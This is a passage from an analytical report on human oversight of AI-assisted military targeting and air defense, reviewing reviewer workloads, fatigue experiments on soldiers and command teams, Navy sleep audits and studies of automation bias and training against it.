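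A firmer safeguard would be software that blocks a target from going to a commander until somebody has looked at a recent image of it. Commanders would object that this could hold up hundreds of valid targets on the first day of a war, when surprise matters most. They could keep an override if it recorded who used it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. Checking whether a fixed building next to a known base is still part of that base seems feasible for a military with its own satellites.

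The staff cuts also matter for training. In 2018, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose job includes developing training programs and doctrine to reduce civilian deaths. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the Trump administration has tried to close the center but needs Congress to change the law first.

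### Minutes per target

At this pace, the average time available to check each target is roughly the number of trained reviewers multiplied by the minutes each one works in a day, divided by the number of targets that day.

The table below is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in Iran. It assumes that reviewers work 12 hours without a break, do nothing else, and look at each target once. The middle column is loosely based on CENTCOM's count of 5,500 targets, which is about 390 a day over an assumed period of two weeks.

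| Reviewers | 100 targets a day | 400 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 minutes | 9 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| 20 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 36 minutes | about 14 minutes |
| 100 | 12 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour 12 minutes |

With 20 reviewers and 400 targets, reviewers would have 36 minutes for each target, which might well be enough to compare a new satellite image with an old one and search for a school's website, though four minutes probably wouldn't be. If two people had to check each target independently, every figure in the table would halve.

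Speed on the day may not have been the constraint in Minab, though. The Post traced the mistake to an intelligence error, and the strike came on the first day, so planners had probably chosen the target beforehand. If re-verifying an old target takes an hour, twenty reviewers working 12-hour days could check 5,500 targets in about 23 days. That is a lot of work, but it is possible before a planned war if somebody orders it.

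The average also doesn't show how rarely a reviewer would find a mistake. If one target in 200 were a mistake, a reviewer who checks 20 a day would see one about every ten days, though the team would still face two a day at 400 targets a day. Approval would be correct for the other 199, so reviewers could get into the habit of approving. Ordinary experience with the system might therefore make them worse at catching mistakes. Instructors could counter that by regularly including false targets in exercises, which would also show how many each person catches.

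Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of AI models don't adequately assess how people work with AI under stress, in a hierarchy and with little time. In a hypothetical test, software might recognize launchers in 95 out of 100 images, but that score wouldn't show whether a major at the end of a shift would question its answer on one of the other five.

The House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took up the same problem at a hearing on September 16, 2026. It heard from five witnesses, mostly from human rights groups and research institutes. They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has helped to make, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) included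 nobody from the Defense Department, so the hearing was unlikely to produce the missing facts about staffing and review times. One witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, had earlier identified the scale of AI targeting as the new feature of the Iran war, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*.

Supporters of these systems accept that people must decide. Votel, now retired, told Task & Purpose that he favors using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, drew the line between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. But a system can cross this line without any change to its software. If commanders double the number of targets and keep the same reviewers, the reviewers give each approval less thought, and at some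 point the software is choosing the targets in practice.

Software could also make checking targets faster. A program that can find a missile launcher in a satellite image might also detect a new wall around a building. Whether such software saves civilians depends partly on whether commanders use the extra speed to check targets or to attack more of them.

A minimum review time for each target would force commanders to match the number of targets to the number of reviewers. It would also slow them somewhat, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists deciding faster than the adversary as one of the advantages AI can give a military. Time alone would not be enough, because a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a file and learn nothing if its only image is ten years old.

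The best-known claim about short reviews comes from Israel's war in Gaza, where Israeli forces used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected fighters. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike Lavender had suggested. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. Drawing on a 2024 news report, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence in an identification that Israel's commanders required under their rules of engagement. They discuss it only in a footnote, so the question remains open. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that the group has separately documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza and assessed the risks to civilians. More reviewers and better training might have prevented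 some errors if the reviews did last only seconds, but even well-trained operators would have kept producing any error rate that commanders had knowingly accepted.

### Whether analysts need a certificate

The US directive applies only to weapon systems, so an analyst who uses Maven would need an operator's certificate only if Maven counts as part of a weapon system.

On the narrower reading, the analyst needs no certificate, because Maven doesn't launch anything and the Tomahawk's crew operates the weapon. Congress seems to read the directive this way. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change", which it wouldn't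 be if the directive already covered such software.

The narrower reading seems more plausible. The broader one relies on the Pentagon's dictionary, which has long defined a weapon system as a weapon together with the related equipment and people it needs to work. A cruise missile needs coordinates, so the software that supplies them and the analyst who uses it might count as part of the system. But a missile also needs satellites, weather forecasts and fuel, and if everything a weapon depends on belongs to the weapon system, the 2023 exclusion would exclude very little. A service that wanted to certify its analysts could do so under either reading.

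Other rules fill part of the gap. The US military separately trains and certifies some targeting specialists, such as those who measure coordinates or estimate harm to civilians. These skills overlap with the analyst's job but don't include knowing when a particular program tends to be wrong. The non-binding Political Declaration recommends training that comes closer to teaching this, and that would cover both the analyst and the general who approves the target.

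Extending the directive to mission planning would presumably bring analysts under the same certificate as weapon operators, which has no pass standard.

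## Experiments on tired operators and long watches

A certificate records what an operator could do on the day of the test, presumably when rested. Real incidents reveal little about how much of that ability remains after a hard week. Fatigue may have contributed to the incidents at Kunduz and on the Gettysburg, but nobody can separate its effect from those of broken equipment, bad information and haste. Experimenters can estimate the effect of fatigue better by giving people similar tasks when they are rested and when they are exhausted. Few have done this with missile crews, so most of the evidence comes from artillery teams, infantry soldiers and officers in simulated command posts.

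### Four artillery teams without sleep

*Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat*, by Banderet, Stokes and colleagues, describes a 1977 experiment in which US Army and Navy researchers put four teams from the 82nd Airborne Division in a tent inside a climate-controlled chamber. Each team was a five-soldier fire direction center, which turns requests for artillery fire into settings for the guns. Some requests needed an immediate answer, and role players complained if it was late or wrong. Others named targets that the guns might have to hit later. The team was supposed to work out those settings in advance, but nobody complained if it didn't.

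Two teams expected to work for up to 86 hours without sleep. The other two faced two stretches of 38 hours with a long rest in between.

| Team | Expected task | How it ended | Advance work never done in the first 36 hours | Weather corrections never updated in the first 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 86 hours | Withdrew after 48 hours | 21% | 100% |
| 2 | 38 hours, twice | Finished both | 4% | 12% |
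| 3 | 38 hours, twice | Finished both, the second with a man missing | 12% | 36% |
| 4 (least experienced) | Up to 86 hours | Withdrew after 45 hours | 30% | 86% |

All four teams generally stayed accurate on the urgent requests until they stopped, although three of them became more than 35 percent slower at the most routine ones. But the work they had to start themselves lapsed, most of all the weather corrections, which were the job of one man whom nobody reminded.

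The radio operator in Team 4 showed both patterns. He almost always decoded the target locations that his teammates were waiting for, but the share of unit position reports he left undecoded rose from about 30 percent to 80 percent. He also missed calls to his own station, sometimes apparently because he had briefly fallen asleep.

Performance on drilled tasks sometimes declined. Team 1's serious errors increased on its second day, and some of its mistakes in the last eight hours "endangered" friendly troops in the simulation. The other teams had no such increase.

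Experience may have helped, since Team 4 left more work undone than Team 1, which also expected 86 hours. But this compares only two teams, and they also differed in leadership and organization. Expecting 86 hours may itself have worn both teams down.

In a later chapter, *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*, Army researchers Belenky, Penetar and colleagues describe a more dramatic version of this experiment. The experimenters sometimes requested fire on a target such as a hospital. Early on, the teams checked their map and questioned the request. After about 24 hours, they had stopped updating the map, and they fired "without hesitation".

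The hospital story would be a striking example of judgment failing while a drilled routine continued, but it is an anecdote without numbers. The original report mentions no requests to fire on hospitals and doesn't count how often anyone objected. It presents only selected data, so the researchers may have made such requests without publishing the results. The retelling also describes the teams in general as falling behind on their advance work, but Team 2 left only 4 percent of it undone.

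### Two accounts from combat

Belenky interviewed soldiers after a friendly-fire incident in the 1991 Gulf War. They had gone more than 48 hours with only brief, broken sleep when an Iraqi column ran into their line of Bradley armored vehicles at about 1 a.m. In the fight, Bradleys on the right of the line destroyed two on the left. All the men inside escaped. Belenky and colleagues conclude that the gunners could still aim and fire accurately but no longer knew which direction was forward. Lost sleep is a plausible reason, though it was also dark, and the two destroyed Bradleys had been moving among burning Iraqi vehicles.

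In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made as an Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

Ramos's account conveys how convincing a wrong picture can be when every report agrees with it, as on the Vincennes. It can't establish whether a rested officer would have asked another question or how often such mistakes happen. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision.

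### Aiming and holding fire

These cases suggest that a tired soldier may keep the drilled response, to aim and fire, after losing the judgment to hold back. In an air defense crew, this would be dangerous because the crew would still launch the missile on time but without checking its target.

An experiment that Smith and colleagues published in 2019 comes closest to testing this. According to the review *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, 15 soldiers did a demanding shooting task that required them to tell friends from foes after normal sleep, after one night with at most two hours of sleep, and after two such nights. They made more identification errors after the first short night, but their accuracy in hitting foes didn't change significantly even after the second. These results fit that idea, but with only 15 soldiers the experiment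 could easily have missed a modest decline in aim.

Sleep loss can impair soldiers' ability to notice targets more than their ability to aim. In research cited by Belenky and colleagues, soldiers who had been awake for 90 hours could still group their shots at a fixed target as tightly as when rested. When targets popped up at random times and places, their performance fell below 10 percent of its normal level.

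However, sleep loss can worsen aim. *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning* cites earlier live-fire tests in which sleep loss made conventional troops less accurate but did not affect the accuracy of highly trained special forces. The two groups were tested in separate experiments, so the difference may not be entirely due to training.

*A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers’ cognitive and psychomotor performance* (Koedijk, Landman and colleagues, 2026) compared experts with less experienced soldiers. The experts were 15 Dutch special operations troops with an average of about five years' service, and the others were 17 support soldiers with about a year and a half. Each soldier cleared eight virtual rooms containing armed and unarmed people, stayed awake all night, and cleared eight similar rooms the next morning.

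The experts shot fewer unarmed people, averaging 0.27 per test out of a possible four, compared with 0.88 for the support soldiers. They also made 72 percent of the scored checks for hidden threats, while the support soldiers made 57 percent.

The night without sleep had no significant effect on either measure. This doesn't necessarily contradict Smith's result, because everyone took the tired test second, so practice could have hidden a decline. Testing also took place between 8:45 a.m. and noon, when the body clock makes people more alert than before dawn. Koedijk and colleagues expected training to make the experts more resistant to sleep loss, but the experiment couldn't show whether it did because neither group got measurably worse.

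Soldiers can find it hard to hold fire even when they haven't lost sleep. *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* describes a live-fire task in which most targets were ones to shoot, and soldiers wrongly fired at about 40 percent of the rest. The paper attributes the high rate to the repetitive task, which made firing hard to suppress. A missile crew whose exercises almost always simulate real attacks could acquire the same habit.

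The claim that fatigue impairs judgment before drilled skills has some support, mostly from small experiments, but it needs refining. Researchers disagree about whether lost sleep does more harm to complex tasks or simple ones. Belenky and colleagues say complex thinking suffers most, while Koedijk and colleagues cite research that simple tasks do. The artillery experiment suggests that complexity may matter less than whether something prompts the task. Performance held up on the complicated calculations for urgent fire missions because someone on the radio was demanding an answer, but it declined on decoding position reports, a simpler task that nobody was waiting for.

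In air defense, an alarm prompts the crew to fire, but operators usually have to decide for themselves to check a track's altitude or ask another battery about it. If tired crews mainly drop the tasks that nothing prompts, they will skip these checks first. This is especially dangerous in automatic mode. In consent mode, the operator at least has to answer a prompt, though a tired operator may answer out of habit.

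A display could prompt the check by not accepting a decision until the operator had entered the track's altitude. This would take a few seconds, and operators might learn to type the number without thinking. But there is some reason to expect tired people to follow a fixed procedure. Sleep Education's *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Troops' Moral Decision-making Ability* (2010) reports a study in which 71 Norwegian officer cadets went "by the book" more often in difficult moral decisions when they were short of sleep. This tendency helps if the rules require a second look before firing, but not in situations the rules don't cover.

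### Tired teams in a command post

*Effects of Fatigue on Simulation-Based Team Decision Making Performance* (Barnes, Coovert and colleagues, 2004) describes an Air Force experiment on a task closer to air defense. The participants were 30 officers waiting to begin training as air battle managers, who direct fighters and other aircraft from a radar plane or a ground station. After a week that included 30 hours of instruction on the simulation, they worked in teams of three from Friday evening until Saturday morning. One officer controlled fighters, another bombers and jammers, and the third reconnaissance aircraft. Each team flew eight 40-minute missions of roughly equal difficulty.

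Team scores fell as the night went on, even though practice should have raised them. The report gives the decline as 0.8 points per unit of time but doesn't explain how large a point or a unit of time is, so the size of the decline is hard to interpret. The analysis also seems to count each team's score three times, once for each member, which would make the result look more certain than data from ten teams can justify. The participants were trainees, so the experiment can't show how well experienced controllers would have coped.

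*Do Teams Adapt to Fatigue in a Synthetic C2 Task?* (Chaiken, Elliott and colleagues, 2004) examined how fatigue changed the way teams worked. Tired officers opened fewer of the windows that gave details about aircraft and targets, issued fewer orders and destroyed fewer enemy forces, but they kept to the division of work they had agreed on beforehand. In real air defense, a crew like this might look well organized to a supervisor even if nobody had looked up the information that would identify a friendly jet.

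Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* reports that sleep loss also made it harder for people to adapt to the unexpected in a laboratory task, which researchers at Washington State University built to imitate decisions in a crisis. An operator who has labeled a track as hostile needs to be able to change that judgment when new data contradicts it.

Working in a team can offset some of the harm from sleep loss. In *Effects of Sleep Loss on Team Decision Making*, Pasto, Thompson and colleagues (2007) kept 16 four-person teams awake for 30 hours. Three members of each team judged the threat posed by contacts on a military surveillance display and sent their assessments to a leader, who made the final decision. The teams became slower and less accurate, but sleep loss did less harm to people working in a team than to people doing the same task alone.

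A study of 171 British officer cadets had a more encouraging result. Some did math problems when they were fresh, and others after military drills, a night watch and too little sleep. Tired cadets working alone did worse than alert ones, but tired teams did as well as alert teams, according to Safety+Health's *Researchers suggest working in a team when fatigued*. ISHN's *Teamwork can help overcome fatigue, study finds* explains that the problems tested whether people would drop a familiar method when a new situation required another. A team solving math problems can also take its time, and its members' ranks don't affect which answer is right.

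Other experiments found that tiredness damages teamwork. Pasto and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study in which sleepy team members left the effort to others. They think the results differed partly because the members of their own teams had tasks that depended on one another. Lutton (2026) reports on a January study in which people cooperated less after 21 hours awake and overestimated how well their team was working. A crew in that state would be a poor judge of whether it needed relief.

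None of these experiments recreated the situation on the Gettysburg, where somebody had to contradict the captain. The Air Force teams had no designated leader, and Pasto's team members sent their judgments electronically. Tired sailors probably speak up less, since they start fewer tasks on their own, but the experiments did not test this. Stress exposure training might help, but trainers would need to test it on crews who were short of sleep as well as under pressure.

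### The quiet watch

Even rested people miss more signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. The classic experiments on it date from the Second World War, when British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols seemed to miss contacts late in their shifts. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps, once a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about one double jump in six during the first half hour and more than one in four for the rest of the two-hour session.

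Most of the decline in performance came within an hour, so operators can't stay near their starting level through a watch of eight or 12 hours without help. Mackworth found that people kept up their performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or if someone told them after each signal whether they had caught it. The artillery teams also did best on the work for which they got feedback.

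Ordinary air defense provides very little feedback. A Patriot operator may watch for weeks without seeing a real missile, and if he overlooks a friendly jet that the computer has mislabeled, he may never find out unless the battery fires. Supervisors could insert simulated tracks during a watch and tell operators how they did. On a live battery, they would need a reliable way to prevent a simulated track from setting off a real launch and to keep the crew from dismissing a real missile as a test. Rotating operators is simpler, but it requires more handovers, and a handover went wrong on the Gettysburg.

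Training can teach an operator to recognize drowsiness and ask for relief, and it can let crews practice a full-length watch. The studies of Mackworth's volunteers and the artillery teams can't show whether such practice slows the decline in performance, because the researchers didn't compare people who had practiced with people who hadn't.

### How much crews sleep

US Navy crews get far less sleep than Navy standards allow for. In a 2021 report, the GAO found that only about 14 percent of officers had slept the recommended seven hours or more on their latest deployment, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy needs to do a better job managing fatigue among sleep-deprived sailors* (2021). Another 67 percent had slept five hours or less. About 84 percent said fatigue-related conditions among the crew often or sometimes affected the ship's operations.

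The results of the Navy's own assessment, which it sent to Congress in March 2023, were not much better. According to the GAO, sailors on surface ships slept an average of 5.25 hours a day, although the standard calls for at least 7.5 hours to be available for sleep. The Navy blamed crew shortages and bad mattresses, among other things. Over a week, that average leaves a sailor nearly 16 hours short of the standard, or about two nights' sleep.

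The military has been slow to fix this. By September 2025, according to the GAO, the Navy had extended its crew rest policy to aircraft carrier crews. By January 2026 it had put one office in charge of fatigue, and it expected to have a plan to fund and introduce a system for managing the risk by September 2027, more than six years after the 2021 report. The GAO found that officials did not formally designate a body to oversee work on fatigue across the Defense Department until February 2026.

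These audits don't single out Army air defense crews, but the problem extends beyond ships. For more than a decade, the Pentagon has found that most service members sleep six hours or less a night, according to the GAO (2024). Patriot operators reported 12-to-24-hour shifts in 2019, and the longest of these leave little room for proper sleep.

Commanders may be more tired than their crews. At the Army's desert training center in California, Belenky and colleagues found that members of squads and vehicle crews slept seven to eight hours a night, while people at battalion and brigade headquarters slept little more than four. Over the two-week exercise, the squads' and crews' performance improved while that of the headquarters staff declined. If air defense follows the same pattern, the officer who decides whether to put a battery in automatic mode may be more tired than the operator who supervises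 it.

Airline pilots work under much firmer limits. Under US rules for passenger airlines, a crew of two pilots can be on duty for nine to 14 hours, depending on when they start and how many flights they make, and can fly for only eight or nine of those hours. Each pilot must first have ten hours off, including the chance for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. The rules allow limited extensions for unforeseen events. A pilot who is too tired to fly safely must say so, and the airline must then find a replacement or cancel the flight.

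The Navy's 7.5 hours of sleep isn't far below the airline figure, but an airline has to ground the plane if its crew can't get the required sleep. An absolute limit like that would be unrealistic in combat, because a ship's captain can't postpone a missile attack, and a battery that stood down whenever its crew was tired would leave a base undefended.

Most nights of a deployment aren't emergencies, so a service could set a firm limit for ordinary watches and let a commander exceed it during an attack, as long as the commander recorded the decision and gave the crew time to recover. Shorter watches would require more people, because covering a console around the clock takes two crews with 12-hour watches and three with eight-hour watches.

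Commanders who cut sleep to get more work done may not gain much. Belenky and colleagues describe a computer model of artillery units whose soldiers slept four, five, six or seven hours a night, depending on the unit. For the first two or three days, the four-hour unit delivered a larger volume of accurate fire because it had more hours to work. After that, it delivered less per day than the seven-hour unit, and its output kept falling.

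## Experiments on training against over-reliance on machines

Even well-rested people make mistakes because they rely too much on machines, a tendency called automation bias. The Political Declaration recommends training to reduce it, and psychologists have been testing ways to do this since the 1990s. In a typical experiment, a computer helps someone with a task and fails at moments the researchers chose in advance. Some training has reduced errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and other training has reduced errors of omission, in which they miss a problem when no alert comes. No method in these experiments clearly reduced both.

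### Students with a fallible assistant

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes experiments that grew out of work with Kathleen Mosier on automated cockpits. In one, 80 students did a computer task that simulated flying an airliner. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for six more. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught any of its errors by glancing at those.

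Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

The students thought the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, so misplaced faith in its accuracy doesn't explain why they didn't check it. Those who felt it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Hawley and colleagues want operators to learn how often a system errs, but knowing that may not be enough to make them check it.

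The aid raised the students' overall scores from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89, but on its own it would have been right 88 times. The students caught between five and six of its 12 errors, but mishandled about five of the 88 events it got right. Putting a person in charge of the aid therefore added less than one correct response in 100.

Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they must. The rest also had to check, and the experimenters explained to them the two kinds of error and how to avoid each one. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

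The explanation reduced errors of commission. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by those told only that they could check. An order to check had no clear effect without the explanation. The reminder on the screen didn't help either, nor did a second crew member, though that person also had multiplication problems to solve. None of these measures reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the published account of the crew experiment, reports the same pattern.

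An operator can check a wrong instruction, but when the aid misses an event, the operator has to look at the gauges without a prompt. The sleep-deprived artillery teams also dropped unprompted work first. The students took the test right after a short briefing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would have lasted a month.

Experienced professionals can also rely too much on machines. In *Human Sergeants, Robot Soldiers*, Barnett and Holmquist describe a simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in which pilots responded to a computer's report of an engine fire that their other instruments didn't confirm. The more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Barnett and Holmquist warned in 2001 that soldiers could have similar trouble with semi-autonomous weapons, and they urged the Army to study the problem before fielding such weapons. In 2003, Patriot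 crews in Iraq believed their computer's false labels.

According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), Skitka conceded that there were no quick answers but thought the most immediate step was to point out likely errors during training.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

A more demanding method is to let trainees experience the errors. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. In a four-hour first session, they learned to find and fix faults by hand. On another day, they practiced with an aid that sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

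All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid missed two out of ten faults during practice, and the experimenter gave feedback so that they would notice the misses. Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred.

The aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80 percent also missed that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid fail during practice. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The warned students had apparently learned from a single real failure what the others had learned during practice. For an air defense crew, the first real failure may kill somebody, so the appeal of failure training is that the crew first sees the system fail in a simulator.

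The training did not reduce errors of commission. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74 percent of the students accepted its diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. On the first nine faults, the students who rejected it had checked 89 percent of the relevant readings, while those who accepted it had checked 49 percent. But about one in five of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to disprove it.

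In an earlier experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper exposed trainees to false diagnoses instead of missed faults. The trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system any more closely between alarms.

| Training | Following wrong advice | Missing what the aid missed |
|---|---|---|
| Order to verify (Skitka) | No clear effect | No effect |
| Explanation of both errors, plus the order (Skitka) | 2.59 of 6, against 3.84 without either | No effect |
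| Missed faults during practice (Bahner and colleagues) | No effect | 18% against 80% at the first miss, and almost no difference at the second |
| False diagnoses during practice (Manzey and colleagues) | More thorough checking of diagnoses | No closer watch between alarms |

People seem to learn to distrust a particular function rather than the whole machine. This is close to the situation-specific trust that Hawley's team wanted, but it means instructors have to stage each kind of failure they want crews to catch. A Patriot crew that had practiced with objects falsely labeled as missiles might still overlook a drone the radar never reported.

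These results come from groups of about ten students each, who trained and took the test on the same day. There is some other evidence that failures make a strong impression. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. They found that failures had stronger effects than experience of the aid working well.

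Staged failures could make trainees distrust a machine too much. Barnett and Holmquist describe a common pattern in which operators trust a system implicitly until it fails and then distrust it almost completely. Bahner and colleagues didn't measure whether their trainees had begun to reject correct diagnoses, so the training may have had this effect without their detecting it.

### What reviews have concluded

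Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency, or failing to monitor a machine closely enough, affects experts as well as beginners and can't be overcome by simple practice. It arises when people have several tasks competing for their attention, as a crew in an air battle does. They also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

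Manzey, who co-wrote the review, had helped run the failure experiments, so he knew that training could have some effect. The two positions are compatible if "prevent" means eliminate. Even the students who had heard Skitka's explanation followed more than two wrong instructions out of six. Cutting errors by a third would justify a short briefing, but it would not be nearly enough for a policy that counts on operators to catch most of a weapon's mistakes.

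More recent work suggests that people who use a machine in their own field may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, which might be judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing something like their normal work found weaker evidence of the bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations. But experts also know more about the task, so it is hard to tell whether motivation or skill protected them.

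*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* suggests that skill at a task may reduce over-reliance. Among 210 people who diagnosed wounds with help from an AI, those with certified training in wound care accepted fewer of its wrong recommendations, as did those who were better at diagnosis. The researchers hadn't assigned anyone to the training, so people who sought it out may have been more careful to begin with. Still, the training covered wound care rather than automation bias, so the result fits the view of Drzymala and colleagues that operators over-rely on a computer partly because they can't recognize its mistakes.

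People still show the bias with newer AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The report cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favorable view of AI. Designers can reduce the effort of correcting a label without training the operator.

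Designers can also require people to decide for themselves before seeing an AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely on the AI less when they do this. Explanations of the AI's advice are less dependable. They can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, also favors designs that make people verify the output independently.

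An air defense operator may not have time to decide twice, and it isn't clear how time pressure affects over-reliance on machines. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that people under time pressure relied more on automation in some studies and less in others. Tests on people with plenty of time therefore can't predict what a crew will do in 15 seconds.

### Cadets, civilians and ten aircraft

Most of these participants were civilians. Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in May 2025, with 702 members of the public.

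The public sample came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. It found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. For the comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues kept only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

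All participants saw pictures of aircraft and had to decide whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

In about eight of every nine rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change the original answer. In the rest, the participant moved on without advice. The teammate was either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing and training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

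Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds to measure automation bias and algorithm aversion, because participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted rate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 of 516 trials (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 trials (45.1%) |

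The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones because they count only trials in which the AI was wrong. The raw totals seem to include every easier trial with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and cadets could not have followed wrong advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine kinds of round had an AI adviser, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier trials with AI advice, close to the 516 reported.

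Halving the totals gives 20 out of 258 for the cadets, or 7.8 percent, and 143 out of 796 for the public, or 18.0 percent. These are almost the same as the adjusted rates, so adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI made little difference. The higher figures measure how often bad advice misleads people.

Even those figures may be too low, because a participant who had already given the wrong answer couldn't switch to it when the AI recommended it. The public made more mistakes in practice, so they probably had more trials like this, and the gap between the groups may be larger than it looks.

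The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem, because the researchers counted a participant as following advice only if he changed his answer to match it. If the advice was correct in about half the cadets' trials, their 229 supposed rejections would make up nearly 90 percent of those trials. In most of those cases, the cadet had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from a participant's confidence in his first answer. They nevertheless conclude that whatever made cadets less prone to automation bias didn't make them more willing to accept correct advice. The figures can't support that conclusion if they include people who already agreed with the AI.

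### Whether training explains the gap

The cadets do seem to have followed wrong advice less often. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for each person completing several trials, though the cadets made only 20 such errors. Kahn and colleagues think military education is a likely reason. West Point teaches every cadet about military technology, decision-making and AI, and cadets expect to use such systems in combat. But the researchers say they "cannot definitively prove" that training made the difference, and leave the cause to future work.

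Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point; they chose a military career and the academy selected them. The course director emailed 529 cadets, and fewer than half completed the survey, for a very small amount of course credit. These respondents were mostly men, while the public sample was mostly women and came from nine countries. The researchers adjusted for sex but not for nationality.

The difference in skill is harder to dismiss. The public scored 52 percent in practice, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have no reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's, so they might switch without any special faith in machines. The cadets scored 77 percent, so they had better reason to keep their own answers.

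The researchers adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained. This suggests that skill doesn't explain the whole gap, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so adjusting for those scores leaves some of the difference in skill unaccounted for. If skill does explain the result, training could still help, but instructors should spend the time teaching operators to recognize aircraft rather than lecturing them about automation bias.

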